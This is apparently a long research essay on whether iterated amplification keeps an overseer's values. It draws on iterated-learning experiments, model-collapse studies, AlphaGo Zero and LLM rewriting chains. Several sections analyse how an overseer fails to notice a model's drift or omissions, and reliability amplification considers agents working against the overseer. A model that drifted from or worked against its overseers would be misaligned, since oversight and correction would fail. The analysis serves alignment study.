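Access to the source also helps less if learners can't tell its evidence from their predecessor's. *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu and Griffiths, 2009) used mathematical analysis of Bayesian learners and experiments with people to study chains in which every learner received some data from the environment and something from the previous learner. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) describes the study's two main conditions. In one, the predecessor passed on examples,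 which the learner treated like any other data. Learners at the end of these chains did no better than a person who had seen only the environment's data. In the other, the predecessor passed on its beliefs about how plausible every hypothesis was, and the chains eventually reached the correct answer, however little new data each learner saw.

The two transit rules show why. Suppose each learner sees one recommendation from H, who holds the original rule, and one from the previous learner, without knowing which is which. In the long run, 57% of learners hold the original rule. A learner who sees only H's recommendation adopts it 63% of the time, so the predecessor's contribution makes things slightly worse. A predecessor who has picked up the rival rule can cancel out what H said. (If H repeated the same recommendation to every learner in a chain, the two figures would match exactly, because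 the chain would return to the beliefs that this recommendation produces.)

Now suppose that each learner starts from the previous learner's probabilities for the two rules and updates them on one new recommendation from H. The tenth learner's probabilities then match those of someone who had seen all ten of H's recommendations, and it holds the original rule 99.8% of the time. H does the same amount of work in both chains.

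Most human teaching falls between these conditions. Whalen and colleagues recruited 927 people online to decide which of eight blocks belonged to an invented category. Each person saw a noisy detector test two, four or six of the blocks, and also received the previous person's complete list, labelled as such. Accuracy generally improved over the early generations and then levelled off, at a point that depended on the difficulty of the category and the number of tests. Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objects to the general claim that knowledge can accumulate only if people communicate beliefs about hypotheses, arguing that it would leave no way to explain how people acquired the ability to communicate such beliefs. Her objection does not refute the narrower result about unlabelled examples.

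Iterated amplification resembles the weaker condition in that X trains on finished answers that don't show which parts reflect H's judgement and which come from earlier copies of X. By matching the teacher's probabilities, X learns how plausible each answer is, but not how plausible the different rules behind the answers are. Developers could get closer to the stronger condition by keeping every session H has recorded and training each new H′ on all of them, because passing on all the earlier data is equivalent to passing on a full set of beliefs. One weakness is that the old sessions would show H reacting to subanswers from less capable versions of X.

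### When the world supplies the evidence

The source of the renewed evidence also matters. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, question an assumption in Griffiths and Kalish's analysis, that a language implies nothing about which things its speakers are likely to encounter. If it does imply something, seeing those things makes some languages more plausible before the learner hears a word. The chain then settles approximately on

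$$\pi(h) = \sum_{x} P(h \mid x)\,Q(x)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that the world presents a set of things $x$, and $P(h \mid x)$ is how plausible language $h$ seems after seeing only those things. The approximation requires each learner to see a representative sample.

One experiment used names for 36 squares that differed in size and shade. The sizes fell into a small group and a large group in one version, and the shades fell into a dark group and a light group in another. In a control version, both varied evenly. Each version had two chains of 20 people, and the first participant in each chain learned 36 random three-letter words. By the end, the words divided the squares by size in the first version and by shade in the second. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the final languages scored about 0.70 against the expected grouping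 and below 0.08 against the other.

Each version had only two chains, and Perfors and Navarro call the results somewhat preliminary. Their journal article has a more cautious title, *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (2014). Still, both pairs of chains developed as the theory predicted.

However, the world's influence did not preserve the original language, and the number of words fell sharply in the early generations. A learner could tell from the squares which distinctions were useful, but not which random word the first participant had learned for each square. Likewise, new data on costs and passenger numbers could correct X's mistakes about a transit system, but only evidence from H could restore the weight that H gives to single-route riders.

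### Keeping the original data

Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied an easier form of access, in which developers keep the original data and train every new model on them again. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models, each from scratch, on simple children's stories. Error on unseen original stories rose from model to model when generated stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the generated stories to everything collected so far, including the originals. This held for every model size they tried, from 9 million to 125 million parameters.

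The larger training sets alone don't explain the difference, because models trained on purely generated sets that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly.

Their analysis of linear models shows how accumulating data limits the error. Every round introduces new random error. If new data replace old data, each round adds the same amount, one unit, to the expected squared error, so ten rounds add ten units. If data accumulate, the batch added in round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the training set and adds only $1/i^2$ units. Ten rounds then add about 1.55 units, and the total stays below 1.65 however many rounds follow. The same sum kept the total risk small in Chazelle and Wang's schedule. If the training sets grow but contain only generated data, the contributions shrink only as $1/i$, so ten rounds add about 2.9 units and the total has no upper limit.

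Accumulation only slowed the rise in error for image models trained on 200,000 photographs of faces. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. The original photographs of people wearing glasses stayed in the training set throughout, so keeping an example available doesn't guarantee that later models will still learn from it.

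Whether accumulation "avoids collapse" also depends on how collapse is defined. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, avoiding collapse means that error stays bounded over the rounds. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. An X that settled 17% of the way toward its prior would not have collapsed by the first definition but might have by the second. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), which cites Kazdan and colleagues, accumulating too much generated data can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

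New data from the source in every round would match H's continuing role more closely. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), image-generating models trained on a mixture of fresh real samples and their own output remained stable when 90% of the mixture was fresh. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when the share of fresh data is too small. H could never write 90% of X's training answers, so most of the fresh share would have to come from H′, which only approximates H.

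*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a scheme that gives the source a larger role. In each round, the developers generate new questions that target the current model's weaknesses, and a strong, verified labeller answers them. The next model starts from the same base model and trains on all the answers collected so far. No model trains on its predecessor's answers, so errors can't pass from one model to the next in that way. But the scheme needs a labeller who can already answer the questions. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that existing remedies assume a practitioner who controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data, or has correct labels. Developers of iterated amplification would control the loop, but nobody would have correct labels for its hardest questions.

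### True labels in self-distillation

Borup and Andersen worked out exactly what repeated contact with the original labels preserves in one kind of model. In each round, the student's targets are a weighted average, with weight $\alpha$ on the true labels and $1-\alpha$ on the previous model's predictions. The student fits these targets under a penalty of strength $\lambda$. After many rounds, the share of pattern $k$ that survives is

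$$\frac{d_k}{d_k + \lambda/\alpha}$$

where $d_k$ is large for cheap patterns and small for expensive ones, as in Mobahi and colleagues' analysis. The arithmetic is that of the pull-back model with the order of the steps reversed, so that the labels pull first and copying follows. A label weight of 0.25 leads to the same result as a single round of training with four times the penalty:

| Pattern | Kept after one fit | Kept after ten rounds without true labels | Kept after endless rounds with $\alpha$ = 0.25 |
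|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap ($d_k = 99\lambda$) | 99% | 90% | 96% |
| Moderately expensive ($d_k = 9\lambda$) | 90% | 35% | 69% |
| Expensive ($d_k = \lambda$) | 50% | 0.1% | 20% |

The labels preserve every pattern, but the heavily penalized one retains only a fifth of its strength. No value of $\alpha$ can raise it above the 50% that survives a single fit, because the penalty also limits what the student learns from the labels. If an exception for single-route riders is hard for X to learn, H can prevent its complete loss by repeating it in every round, but X may still apply it less strongly than H does.

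Borup and Andersen also derived the label weight that gives the lowest error on a separate set of questions with known answers. On a standard collection of small photographs, estimating the weight this way worked about as well as trying ten fixed weights and picking the best. A developer could estimate the weight this way for transit questions that H can answer unaided. For harder questions, the developer would have to treat the assisted overseer's answer as correct, even though X's errors may already have influenced it.

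### What H can see

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a hundred-page design document and a question about its largest risks. H looks at small parts of the document as needed and divides the question into pieces that depend on less and less of it, and neither H nor H′ ever sees the whole document.

H also sees only one level of the work at a time. X's answer to a subquestion may depend on splits made in an earlier round, which H doesn't review again, so H can't trace a recommendation through every stage back to the facts in the document.

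Suppose H asks which groups would be worse off under the second transit design. X names three groups but leaves out the people whose only bus route the design removes. H weighs the three groups as H always would, and the recommendation still doesn't account for those riders. H's values have not changed, but H had no chance to apply them to the people X left out.

H could prevent the omission by asking about these riders directly. If H routinely asks who depends on a single route, that question enters the records H′ learns from, and every round pulls the treatment of this consideration strongly back toward H's own. H may therefore protect values better by choosing subquestions than by weighing the replies. But Christiano and colleagues expect that X might take over even the task of finding useful subquestions once it is sophisticated enough. A question that X had stopped asking would then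 reach H only if H thought of it independently.

H also cannot check X by looking for H's own method inside it, because X may learn to answer in a completely different way, with shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important because solving every piece separately can be much less efficient. But it also means that X's recommendation can match H's even if X never considered the riders.

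### Taking part and noticing

H can take part in every round and still have little power to correct drift. In the pull-back model, $a$ depends on how often a departure from H's judgement reaches H, how often H notices it, and how much of the correction X learns. Suppose H′ handles half of the relevant cases and notices no departures, while H handles the other half and notices one departure in ten. If X learns each correction fully, $a$ averages 0.05, and X settles almost halfway to its prior.

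Developers could measure part of this by removing a consideration from some of X's subanswers and counting how often H notices. To detect drift itself, H needs something to compare the current X with. For example, H could answer the same question twice, some weeks apart, once with help from the current X and once with help from a saved early version. If the answers differ more than H's repeated answers normally do, the change in assistant is a likely cause. The difference could be an improvement, so H would still have to examine the reasons. The comparison works only for questions the early version can handle, and some drift might appear only on harder ones.

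### An overseer whose views shift

The 2018 experiments replaced H with a program whose rules never changed. A person's views can change, especially after months of reading X's answers. If those answers rarely mention single-route riders, H may gradually stop considering those riders.

The pull-back model can include a shift in H. If $a$ stays at 0.2, $b$ stays at 0.05, and H moves a tenth of the way toward X's position after each round, then after ten rounds X has moved 20% of the way to its prior and H has moved 10%. After 50 rounds, the figures are 53% and 47%. Eventually both reach the prior, because nothing holds H in place. A smaller shift in H only delays this. If H moves a hundredth of the way each round, halving the remaining distance to the prior takes over 400 rounds, which is probably more than any developer would run.

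A test of agreement between H and X would not detect the change. With a fixed H, X settles at 17% and the gap between them stays at that level. With the shifting H, the gap is only about 6 percentage points after 50 rounds, so X appears more faithful even though it has moved three times as far from H's original judgement as it does with a fixed H.

H may also change for good reasons. X might find that most single-route riders live near a planned tram line, and H might then give the loss of their bus less weight. Keeping the earlier recommendation would then preserve a factual mistake. To tell the two kinds of change apart, developers could have H decide some old cases again before seeing any of X's answers, then compare the new decisions with the recorded ones. Where they differ, H could read the earlier decision and its reasons. If H points to the tram line, H has learned something. If H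 had forgotten the riders and now objects to the newer decision, the process has changed the overseer as well as the model. Developers can use the old records to detect this only in cases that H considered early on, before X's answers had much influence on what H thought to ask.

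## Does added computation correct errors or multiply them?

Even an H whose views never change depends on subanswers from X. If the copies of X and their coordinator catch one another's mistakes, X trains on a better target in every round. If they repeat or combine those mistakes, the next version of X learns them.

### Where another round changes nothing

A pure chain of sampling learners settles at their prior. Amplification moves the resting point. Let $A$ stand for amplification by H and $D$ for distillation, so that one round turns $X$ into $D(A(X))$. The process settles at a model that another round leaves unchanged:

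$$X^* = D(A(X^*))$$

If distillation is perfect, X then gives the same answers as the assisted overseer. Otherwise, the assisted overseer may still do better, but X can't learn the improvement. In both cases, $X^*$ depends on how H splits questions and weighs replies, so it isn't necessarily the prior.

The answer the process settles on may also be wrong. If X always leaves out single-route riders and H doesn't think of them on their own, training X on H's answer reinforces the omission. An X that always mentions these riders could be just as stable, so the result may depend on where the process starts.

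AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned from its own searches, repeated a similar loop of search and retraining. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, its network gives two outputs for any position: a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by both outputs, and arrived at better move probabilities, $\pi$. Training then minimised

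$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In the first term, $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The middle term is the distillation step, which pulls the network's moves toward the moves the search preferred. The last term penalises large weights $\theta$ and so acts as a prior.

The search relies on the network's own estimates of the positions it reaches, so an error in $v$ can distort the search and then spread to $p$. Training on $z$ corrects such errors because the rules of Go determine who won a finished game, whatever the network predicted. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million such games against itself in three days. After ten hours it favoured a weak corner move, but by 47 hours it most often played a different corner move that is also common among professionals.

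Silver and colleagues also trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it with and without search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The network scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, so search still added 2,130 points after 29 million games of training. Without search, the network was rated slightly below the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion. A distilled X might likewise remain much weaker than the assisted overseer it learned from.

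*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes this training as converging toward a fixed point of the search. Christiano proposes that in iterated amplification, letting a model "think longer" could replace the search. He expects that searching for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that longer thinking might if the model starts close enough to being aligned.

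A commenter on that post pointed out that someone eventually wins a game of Go, which ties the network's training to reality. Someone conceded in reply that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general. Iterated amplification has some grounding, because H answers the simplest questions without help from X. But even two Go players moving at random produce a winner, and so a useful signal, whereas ten copies of X guessing at random about a transit design produce nothing comparable. OpenAI similarly says that AlphaGo Zero's method "reinforces an existing training signal", while iterated amplification has to build one up.

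### A Go network with only its own opinion

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this difference into an objection. He imagines a Go network that chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for more steps. Developers train a second network to jump to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps. They then run the second network for 200 more steps, train a third to jump to that result, and so on. Nothing outside the loop measures whether the moves win games.

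If the original network can't keep improving however long it runs, neither can the loop. It will approach the answer the network would eventually have reached by itself, or move among several answers without settling. Training speeds this up without changing the result. The paired image programs that ended up with lighthouses and cathedrals were similarly limited, since each program's only input was the other's output.

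Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person has only a short time.

For that to be true, many short working sessions have to add up to something like one long one. A planner who studies a city for a year remembers in December what she noticed in March, but if 250 planners work for a day each, the last one has only the subanswers and notes that reach her. Yudkowsky doubts that this is enough, and asks how people who can learn no more than algebra in a day could together invent a technique that requires calculus, unless they were following steps they didn't understand. The understanding would then belong to the system as a whole, and no person in it could tell whether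 the system was using the technique for good or ill.

Christiano replies that he hopes to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He isn't relying on a general rule that a system made of well-meaning agents is itself well-meaning. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about how far people can divide up difficult thinking, and wants to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

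Yudkowsky's objection is strongest if important questions don't divide into parts that one person can understand in a day, or if people's settled opinions are poor. A settled opinion can still be wrong about factual matters such as passenger numbers, as in his Go example. For value judgements, H's considered opinion is the standard, so a loop that converged on it would have succeeded. The danger is that the loop converges on a hasty opinion instead. For example, H might give weight to single-route riders after a week with the plans, but not in any session short enough to generate training data.

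### Ten subanswers and three votes

How errors combine depends on how H uses the subanswers. Suppose a final answer needs ten subanswers, each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. If a single wrong subanswer spoils the result, the failure rate is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} = 9.6\%$$

H could instead put each subquestion to three copies of X and take the majority answer. With independent errors, and only one wrong answer available, the majority is wrong with probability

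$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 = 0.03\%$$

Ten majority answers then have a combined failure rate of 0.3%, so the assisted overseer is more reliable than a single copy of X, even though it answers a harder question.

The difference grows when each answer becomes part of the answer to a harder question in a later round. The following figures are for a hypothetical case in which X copies its target perfectly and every question needs ten answers from the level below.

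| How H combines subanswers | Error rate of X at the start | One level up | Two levels up | Three levels up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per subquestion | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Majority of three copies | 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| Majority of three copies | 5% | 7% | 13% | 39% |

With voting, each level is more reliable than the last if the starting error rate is below about 3.5%, and less reliable if it is above that. A small difference in X's initial quality can therefore determine whether extra computation corrects errors or multiplies them.

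These figures are optimistic because copies of one model share errors. The copies have identical weights, so their answers differ only because of random sampling and how H words the question. If X's training never covered a subject, asking three copies won't fill the gap. In the next table, X is still wrong 1% of the time, but some of its errors affect all three copies at once.

| Proportion of errors common to all copies | Error rate of the majority | Failure rate with ten subanswers |
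|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| One fifth | 0.22% | 2.2% |
| Half | 0.51% | 5.0% |
| All | 1.0% | 9.6% |

Adding voters doesn't correct errors that every copy of X makes. If X is wrong 1% of the time and every copy shares half of those errors, a vote among a thousand copies is still wrong 0.5% of the time. The errors that matter most for drift are probably shared, because all the copies have the same prior.

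Voting can even cause drift, because each round of voting and distillation favours whatever already appeared most often in X's answers. Suppose X mentions single-route riders in 30% of its answers, H includes them only if at least two of three copies do, and X learns to match the resulting frequency. The share falls to 22% after one round, 12% after two, 4% after three and under 0.5% after four. A consideration that began at 70% would rise toward 100% just as quickly.

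H could get the opposite result by collecting every consideration that any copy raises and then judging which ones matter. If ten copies each mention the riders 30% of the time, at least one does so in 97% of cases. Pooling also collects more mistakes, which H has to spend time rejecting. Pooling suits a search for neglected considerations, while voting suits questions with one right answer. Neither method can supply a consideration that X never raises.

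### Building reliability back in

Christiano recognised in 2016 that combining many decisions makes failures more likely, and he proposed reliability amplification to counter this. Three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each agent has a small, independent probability $\varepsilon$ of working against the overseer, the probability that two or more do so is only about $3\varepsilon^2$. When exactly one agent is bad, the vote helps only if the two good agents are better than chance at recognising each other's proposals as good.

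Repetition makes ordinary computers reliable more easily because a calculation has one correct result, while a question about transit may have many acceptable answers. In Christiano's example, an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Three agents will almost always give three different answers, and if they can't agree on which are good, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1%.

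The agents also need similar abilities, since one much cleverer than the others could mislead them. Reliability amplification reduces ability somewhat, because the agents spend time criticising one another's proposals instead of working on the question. Capability amplification, the step that makes the team better than one copy, reduces reliability somewhat. The scheme works only if alternating between the two steps improves both ability and reliability. Christiano thought it plausible but not certain that it would, and warned that cascading failures could otherwise be fatal to the approach.

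Christiano's analysis covers random failures. If X nearly always fails on one type of question, a majority of its copies will fail more often than a single copy does. He treats such failures as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. The omission of single-route riders is a failure of this kind, because the same kind of design triggers it every time.

### When people improve what they pass on

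The participants who redrew Bartlett's owl had no way to improve the drawing. Other experiments are closer to amplification because they give each person a task, a chance to improve on an inherited solution, and a score.

In *Growing knowledge culturally across generations to solve novel, complex tasks* (2021), Tessler, Tsividis and colleagues had 80 people play ten unfamiliar video games in ten chains of eight. Each player had two lives per game, then edited the message inherited from the previous player and passed it on. The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and this number rose by about 1.5 per generation. In most games, the chains reached the same level as people who played alone with unlimited lives, after about the same total number of lives.

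The message box already contained the predecessor's text, so knowledge survived unless someone deleted it. About 80% of the edits were additions. Players could also state a rule directly, much as the more successful learners in Beppu and Griffiths's study passed on beliefs instead of examples. The people who played alone came from a separate experiment, and Tessler and colleagues note that having unlimited lives may have changed how they explored. Still, the chains accumulated knowledge. A player who held a false belief about a game could lose a life because of it, which gave each generation a chance to correct the belief.

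A score doesn't always overcome the learners' bias. In Thompson and Griffiths's *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (2021), participants set the length and base width of a virtual arrowhead. Each saw the previous person's design for three seconds, rebuilt it from memory, tested four variations for a score and submitted a final version. The experiment had four conditions, each with a different best design and 25 chains of ten people. Another 250 people only copied designs, which gave an independent estimate of the shape people drifted toward without scores.

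Their model makes the resting point explicit. If $\mu$ is the design at the centre of the prior and $\theta^*$ is the best design, the chain settles on average at

$$\mu + \beta(\theta^* - \mu), \qquad \beta = \frac{k}{k+\lambda}$$

$k$ measures how strongly testing pulls each learner toward the best design, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly imperfect copying pulls the learner back toward the prior. The chain reaches the best design only if $\lambda$ is zero.

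The results fitted this prediction. Average scores were 950 out of 1,000 when the best design was closest to the one people favoured and 856 when it was farthest away, though scores in the two hardest conditions did not differ significantly. According to the paper's regression, participants' designs lay only about a third of the way from the favoured design to the best one. In the formula, that would mean copying had about twice as much influence as testing. Scores stopped improving after the third generation, even though every new participant tested four more variations.

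Thompson and Griffiths also simulated unbiased learners, who tried four random variations near the inherited design and passed on the best. Those chains converged on the best design in every condition. The task was therefore solvable, and the human chains fell short because each person pulled the design back toward a familiar shape before improving it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) similarly reports that in chains that mix people and algorithms, algorithms can improve performance but human bias may prevent their solutions from lasting.

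Choosing whom to copy can preserve a solution that is hard to learn. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues asked 3,450 people to put six images into a hidden order using as few comparisons as possible. Solutions passed through 12 generations in 20 populations. Participants chose whom to learn from, but only those in half of the populations could see how well potential teachers had performed.

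People discovered two main methods. Selection sort follows a fixed sequence of 15 comparisons and is easy to explain. Gnome sort adjusts to the results so far and sometimes needs only five comparisons, but learners often failed to pick it up. Of the 150 people who started without teachers, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. When participants could see performance, gnome sort became the leading method in eight of the ten populations. When they couldn't, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations by the last four generations.

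Gnome sort survived because so many people chose the best teachers, although selection didn't make it any easier to learn. About 65% of those who learned from a high performer did not become high performers themselves. In a follow-up, people who practised alone for the equivalent of four generations did worse than populations that could see how well teachers performed, but better than populations that passed solutions on without that information.

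H makes a similar choice when comparing several subanswers and keeping the best. But as with Guo and colleagues' filter for generated text, selection preserves only what the selector can recognise. If H judged transit recommendations by predicted cost and total passengers, the more complicated rule that protects single-route riders would have no advantage over a simpler rule that doesn't protect them.

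### Handing over an unfinished discovery

Language models can now run chains like these themselves. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules that an agent explores by issuing short commands. In each life, the agent could earn up to five marks for progress toward an undisclosed goal. Eight agents in a chain played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent played all eight lives and remembered everything.

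All six models learned less in a chain than alone, although the chains kept improving. The eighth agent in a chain performed about as well as a single agent in its fourth life for four of the models, and in its third life or earlier for the other two.

Two control chains helped to locate the loss. In the compaction relay, the writer of each note could read the complete record of every earlier life, but the next player still received only 300 characters. In the record relay, the next player received the complete record itself. These are the average scores in lives five to eight for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the two strongest models, on the ten worlds where its chains had lost most:

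| Condition | What the next player receives | Average marks out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay | A note of the same length, based on all earlier records | 3.47 |
| Record relay | All earlier records | 4.29 |
| One agent with memory | Its own full history | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score. Fitting the record into 300 characters lowered it by about 0.8 marks, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.8. The 1.8 is probably exaggerated, because these worlds were selected for having the greatest loss and some of their chains will have been unlucky. Across all 56 worlds, access to the records recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, still more than half.

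Liu's explanation is that a note contains only what its writer has already worked out. If a rule takes several lives to discover, the early clues look unimportant and never reach the agent who could have combined them. The notes support this. In GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chains, a correctly stated rule survived into the next note 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Worlds the model could solve within two lives showed almost no loss. Asking writers to revise the inherited note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

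The chains preserved conclusions well but lost unfinished evidence. This bears on Christiano's hope that many short sessions can replace a long one, since Liu's agents also worked briefly and depended on notes. Their performance improved greatly when writers could return to the original record. In iterated amplification, X trains on final answers, so a pattern that H could notice only by comparing many cases may disappear between rounds unless developers keep the underlying sessions and H or H′ can consult them. But the agents' weights never changed in these experiments, and the worlds were small and artificial, so the loss may be larger or smaller in training.

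### The closest human counterpart

The arrowhead chains resemble iterated amplification more closely than the other human experiments do. Each participant first reproduced an inherited design imperfectly, as X reproduces its target, and then used extra trials to improve it before passing it on. The sorting experiment also let participants choose among several sources, as H can when comparing answers from different copies. Both experiments are better guides to amplification than Bartlett's owl or the bar-matching chains, in which participants had no better solution to look for.

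These chains still don't include a team that divides one question into parts within a single generation. The closest research on humans may be Hardy, Krafft and colleagues' *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (2022), which analyses how social networks spanning several generations can accumulate information through a shared form of Bayesian inference.

Participants in the arrowhead and sorting experiments also received an objective score, as AlphaGo Zero did from the rules of Go. The results therefore apply most directly to the parts of a transit question that someone could check, such as construction costs. H's own reaction is the only score for the weight H gives to single-route riders. The corresponding pull, $k$, could be far weaker than in the arrowhead task, where even reliable scores moved people only a third of the way.

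## What repeated copying removes first

The chains described so far lost some material within a generation or two and kept other material to the end. When Guo and colleagues retrained models on their own text, rare sentence constructions disappeared first. Experiments with invented languages suggest that, besides frequency, an item's survival depends on whether a learner can work it out from the rest of the language and whether anyone needs it.

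### From 27 words to five

Kirby, Cornish and Smith's 2008 paper *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* reports two versions of the experiment with 27 random words, each for a picture with a different combination of shape, colour and movement. Each version had four chains of ten people. Each participant studied the words for a random 14 pictures, then had to name all 27, including the 13 whose words they had never seen. Cornish stresses in *Language Adapts* (2011) that nobody in these experiments used the words to communicate and participants didn't know anyone would learn from their answers.

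In the plain version, the languages became easier to learn largely by losing words. One chain ended with only five words, which no longer distinguished colours. One word covered everything that moved horizontally, another covered everything that spiralled, and the other three named bouncing objects by shape.

In the other version, whenever a participant gave several pictures the same word, a filter kept only one of those pictures in the next person's training set. These languages also became easier to learn, but they kept more distinctions by building words from reusable parts. In the clearest case, the beginning of a word gave the colour, the middle the shape and the end the movement.

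Both outcomes reduce what a learner has to remember. A language with 27 unrelated words requires 27 separate memories, one built from parts requires nine, and one with a single word for everything requires one. The small training sets also favour parts, as a narrow channel did in the computer simulations. The chance that one particular word is in all ten training sets, and the chance that a single training set leaves out all nine words with an ending for horizontal movement, are

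$$\left(\frac{14}{27}\right)^{10} \approx 0.0014 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{18}{14}\bigg/\binom{27}{14} \approx 0.00015$$

The chance that the word reaches every learner is about one in 700, and the chance that a learner misses the ending is about one in 6,600.

The filter was an artificial substitute for the need to communicate. Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith replaced it with actual communication in their 2015 paper *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*. They first simulated Bayesian learners whose prior favoured languages with short descriptions. Four meanings and four possible words allow 256 languages. Four of these languages use one word for everything, and 24 give every meaning its own word. Eight of those 24 build the words from parts.

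When new learners kept arriving but never had to communicate, the simulated chains favoured the languages with one word for everything. When the same learners kept communicating and no new ones arrived, arbitrary words survived. Languages built from parts became common only when both pressures were present. In experiments with pairs of people, structure likewise developed when new pairs repeatedly took over the language, but not when one pair kept using its own. But new learners may not always be necessary. Raviv and colleagues later found that structure can develop within a single group if people have to talk to several partners about a growing range of meanings.

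### A language model that stops naming colours

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, ran a similar experiment with the language model Llama 3 70B, using six chains of eight generations. The model's weights stayed fixed, and it learned each language from a word list in its prompt. In each generation, two copies learned words for 15 of 27 stimuli, then played a game in which one named a stimulus and the other had to pick it out from several. Both copies then named all 27, and the more structured of the two vocabularies supplied the next generation's word list.

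The words became much easier for the model to reproduce after one generation. But they also grew longer, and the proportion of distinct words fell from 71% in the first generation to 52% in the last. Success in the game did not improve. Even the most structured language from the initial runs, before any transmission between generations, had partly stopped marking colour. It used "ginupepi" for two objects of a certain shape, whether they were blue, green or orange.

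The game was supposed to prevent this kind of ambiguity. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the pressure was too weak, since the prompt recorded only whether the last attempt to communicate each stimulus had succeeded. A task therefore protects a useful distinction only if failing to communicate it affects what the next learner receives. The fall in the number of distinct words was only just statistically significant, so the six chains are weak evidence for its exact size.

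### Ordinary prose under repeated rewriting

Losses are easy to count in invented languages, but those languages lack some properties of ordinary text, such as tone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewritings. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran five chains per text for each combination of model and instruction. They automatically measured length, reading difficulty, positive or negative tone, and toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language.

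To estimate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value $y_{50}$ from its initial value $y_0$:

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0$$

If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads toward $I/(1-s)$, called the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is $1-s$. With $s = 0.2$, the strength is 0.8, and two texts that start ten points apart are two points apart on average after the process runs once.

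Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Tone changed little under "rephrase" but much more under the looser instructions. Across all four properties, attraction was strongest under "continue" and weakest under "rephrase". GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

A strength near 1 shows that the starting point no longer affects the final value, but not that every text ends in the same place, since final values scattered at random would also give a slope near zero. With the two Llama models, tone settled around two separate values, which a single attractor position can't describe. The first rewriting was also a poor predictor of later ones. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B at first produced less toxic text than the smaller Llama, but after nine steps the smaller Llama's text was much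 less toxic than Mistral-7B's.

### A library story after 100 rewritings

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, looked at the content of the texts in more detail. They used only Gemini 3.0 Flash and ran 100 chains of 100 rewritings for each text or set of competing texts. One text was an invented news report that a city called Riverside planned to renovate three libraries. Others varied in certainty, viewpoint or emotion.

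| Measure | Original | After 100 rewritings |
|---|---|---|
| Details present in the library report, out of 26 | 26 | 8.8 |
| Length of the library report | 195 words | about 50 words |
| Gap in certainty between the most cautious and most assertive texts, on a 0–10 scale | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Viewpoints present in a text about data privacy, out of three | 3 | 0.9 |
| Privacy texts that acknowledge trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
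| Angry posts that still read mainly as angry | 100% | 94% |
| Disgusted posts that still read mainly as disgusted | 100% | 4% |

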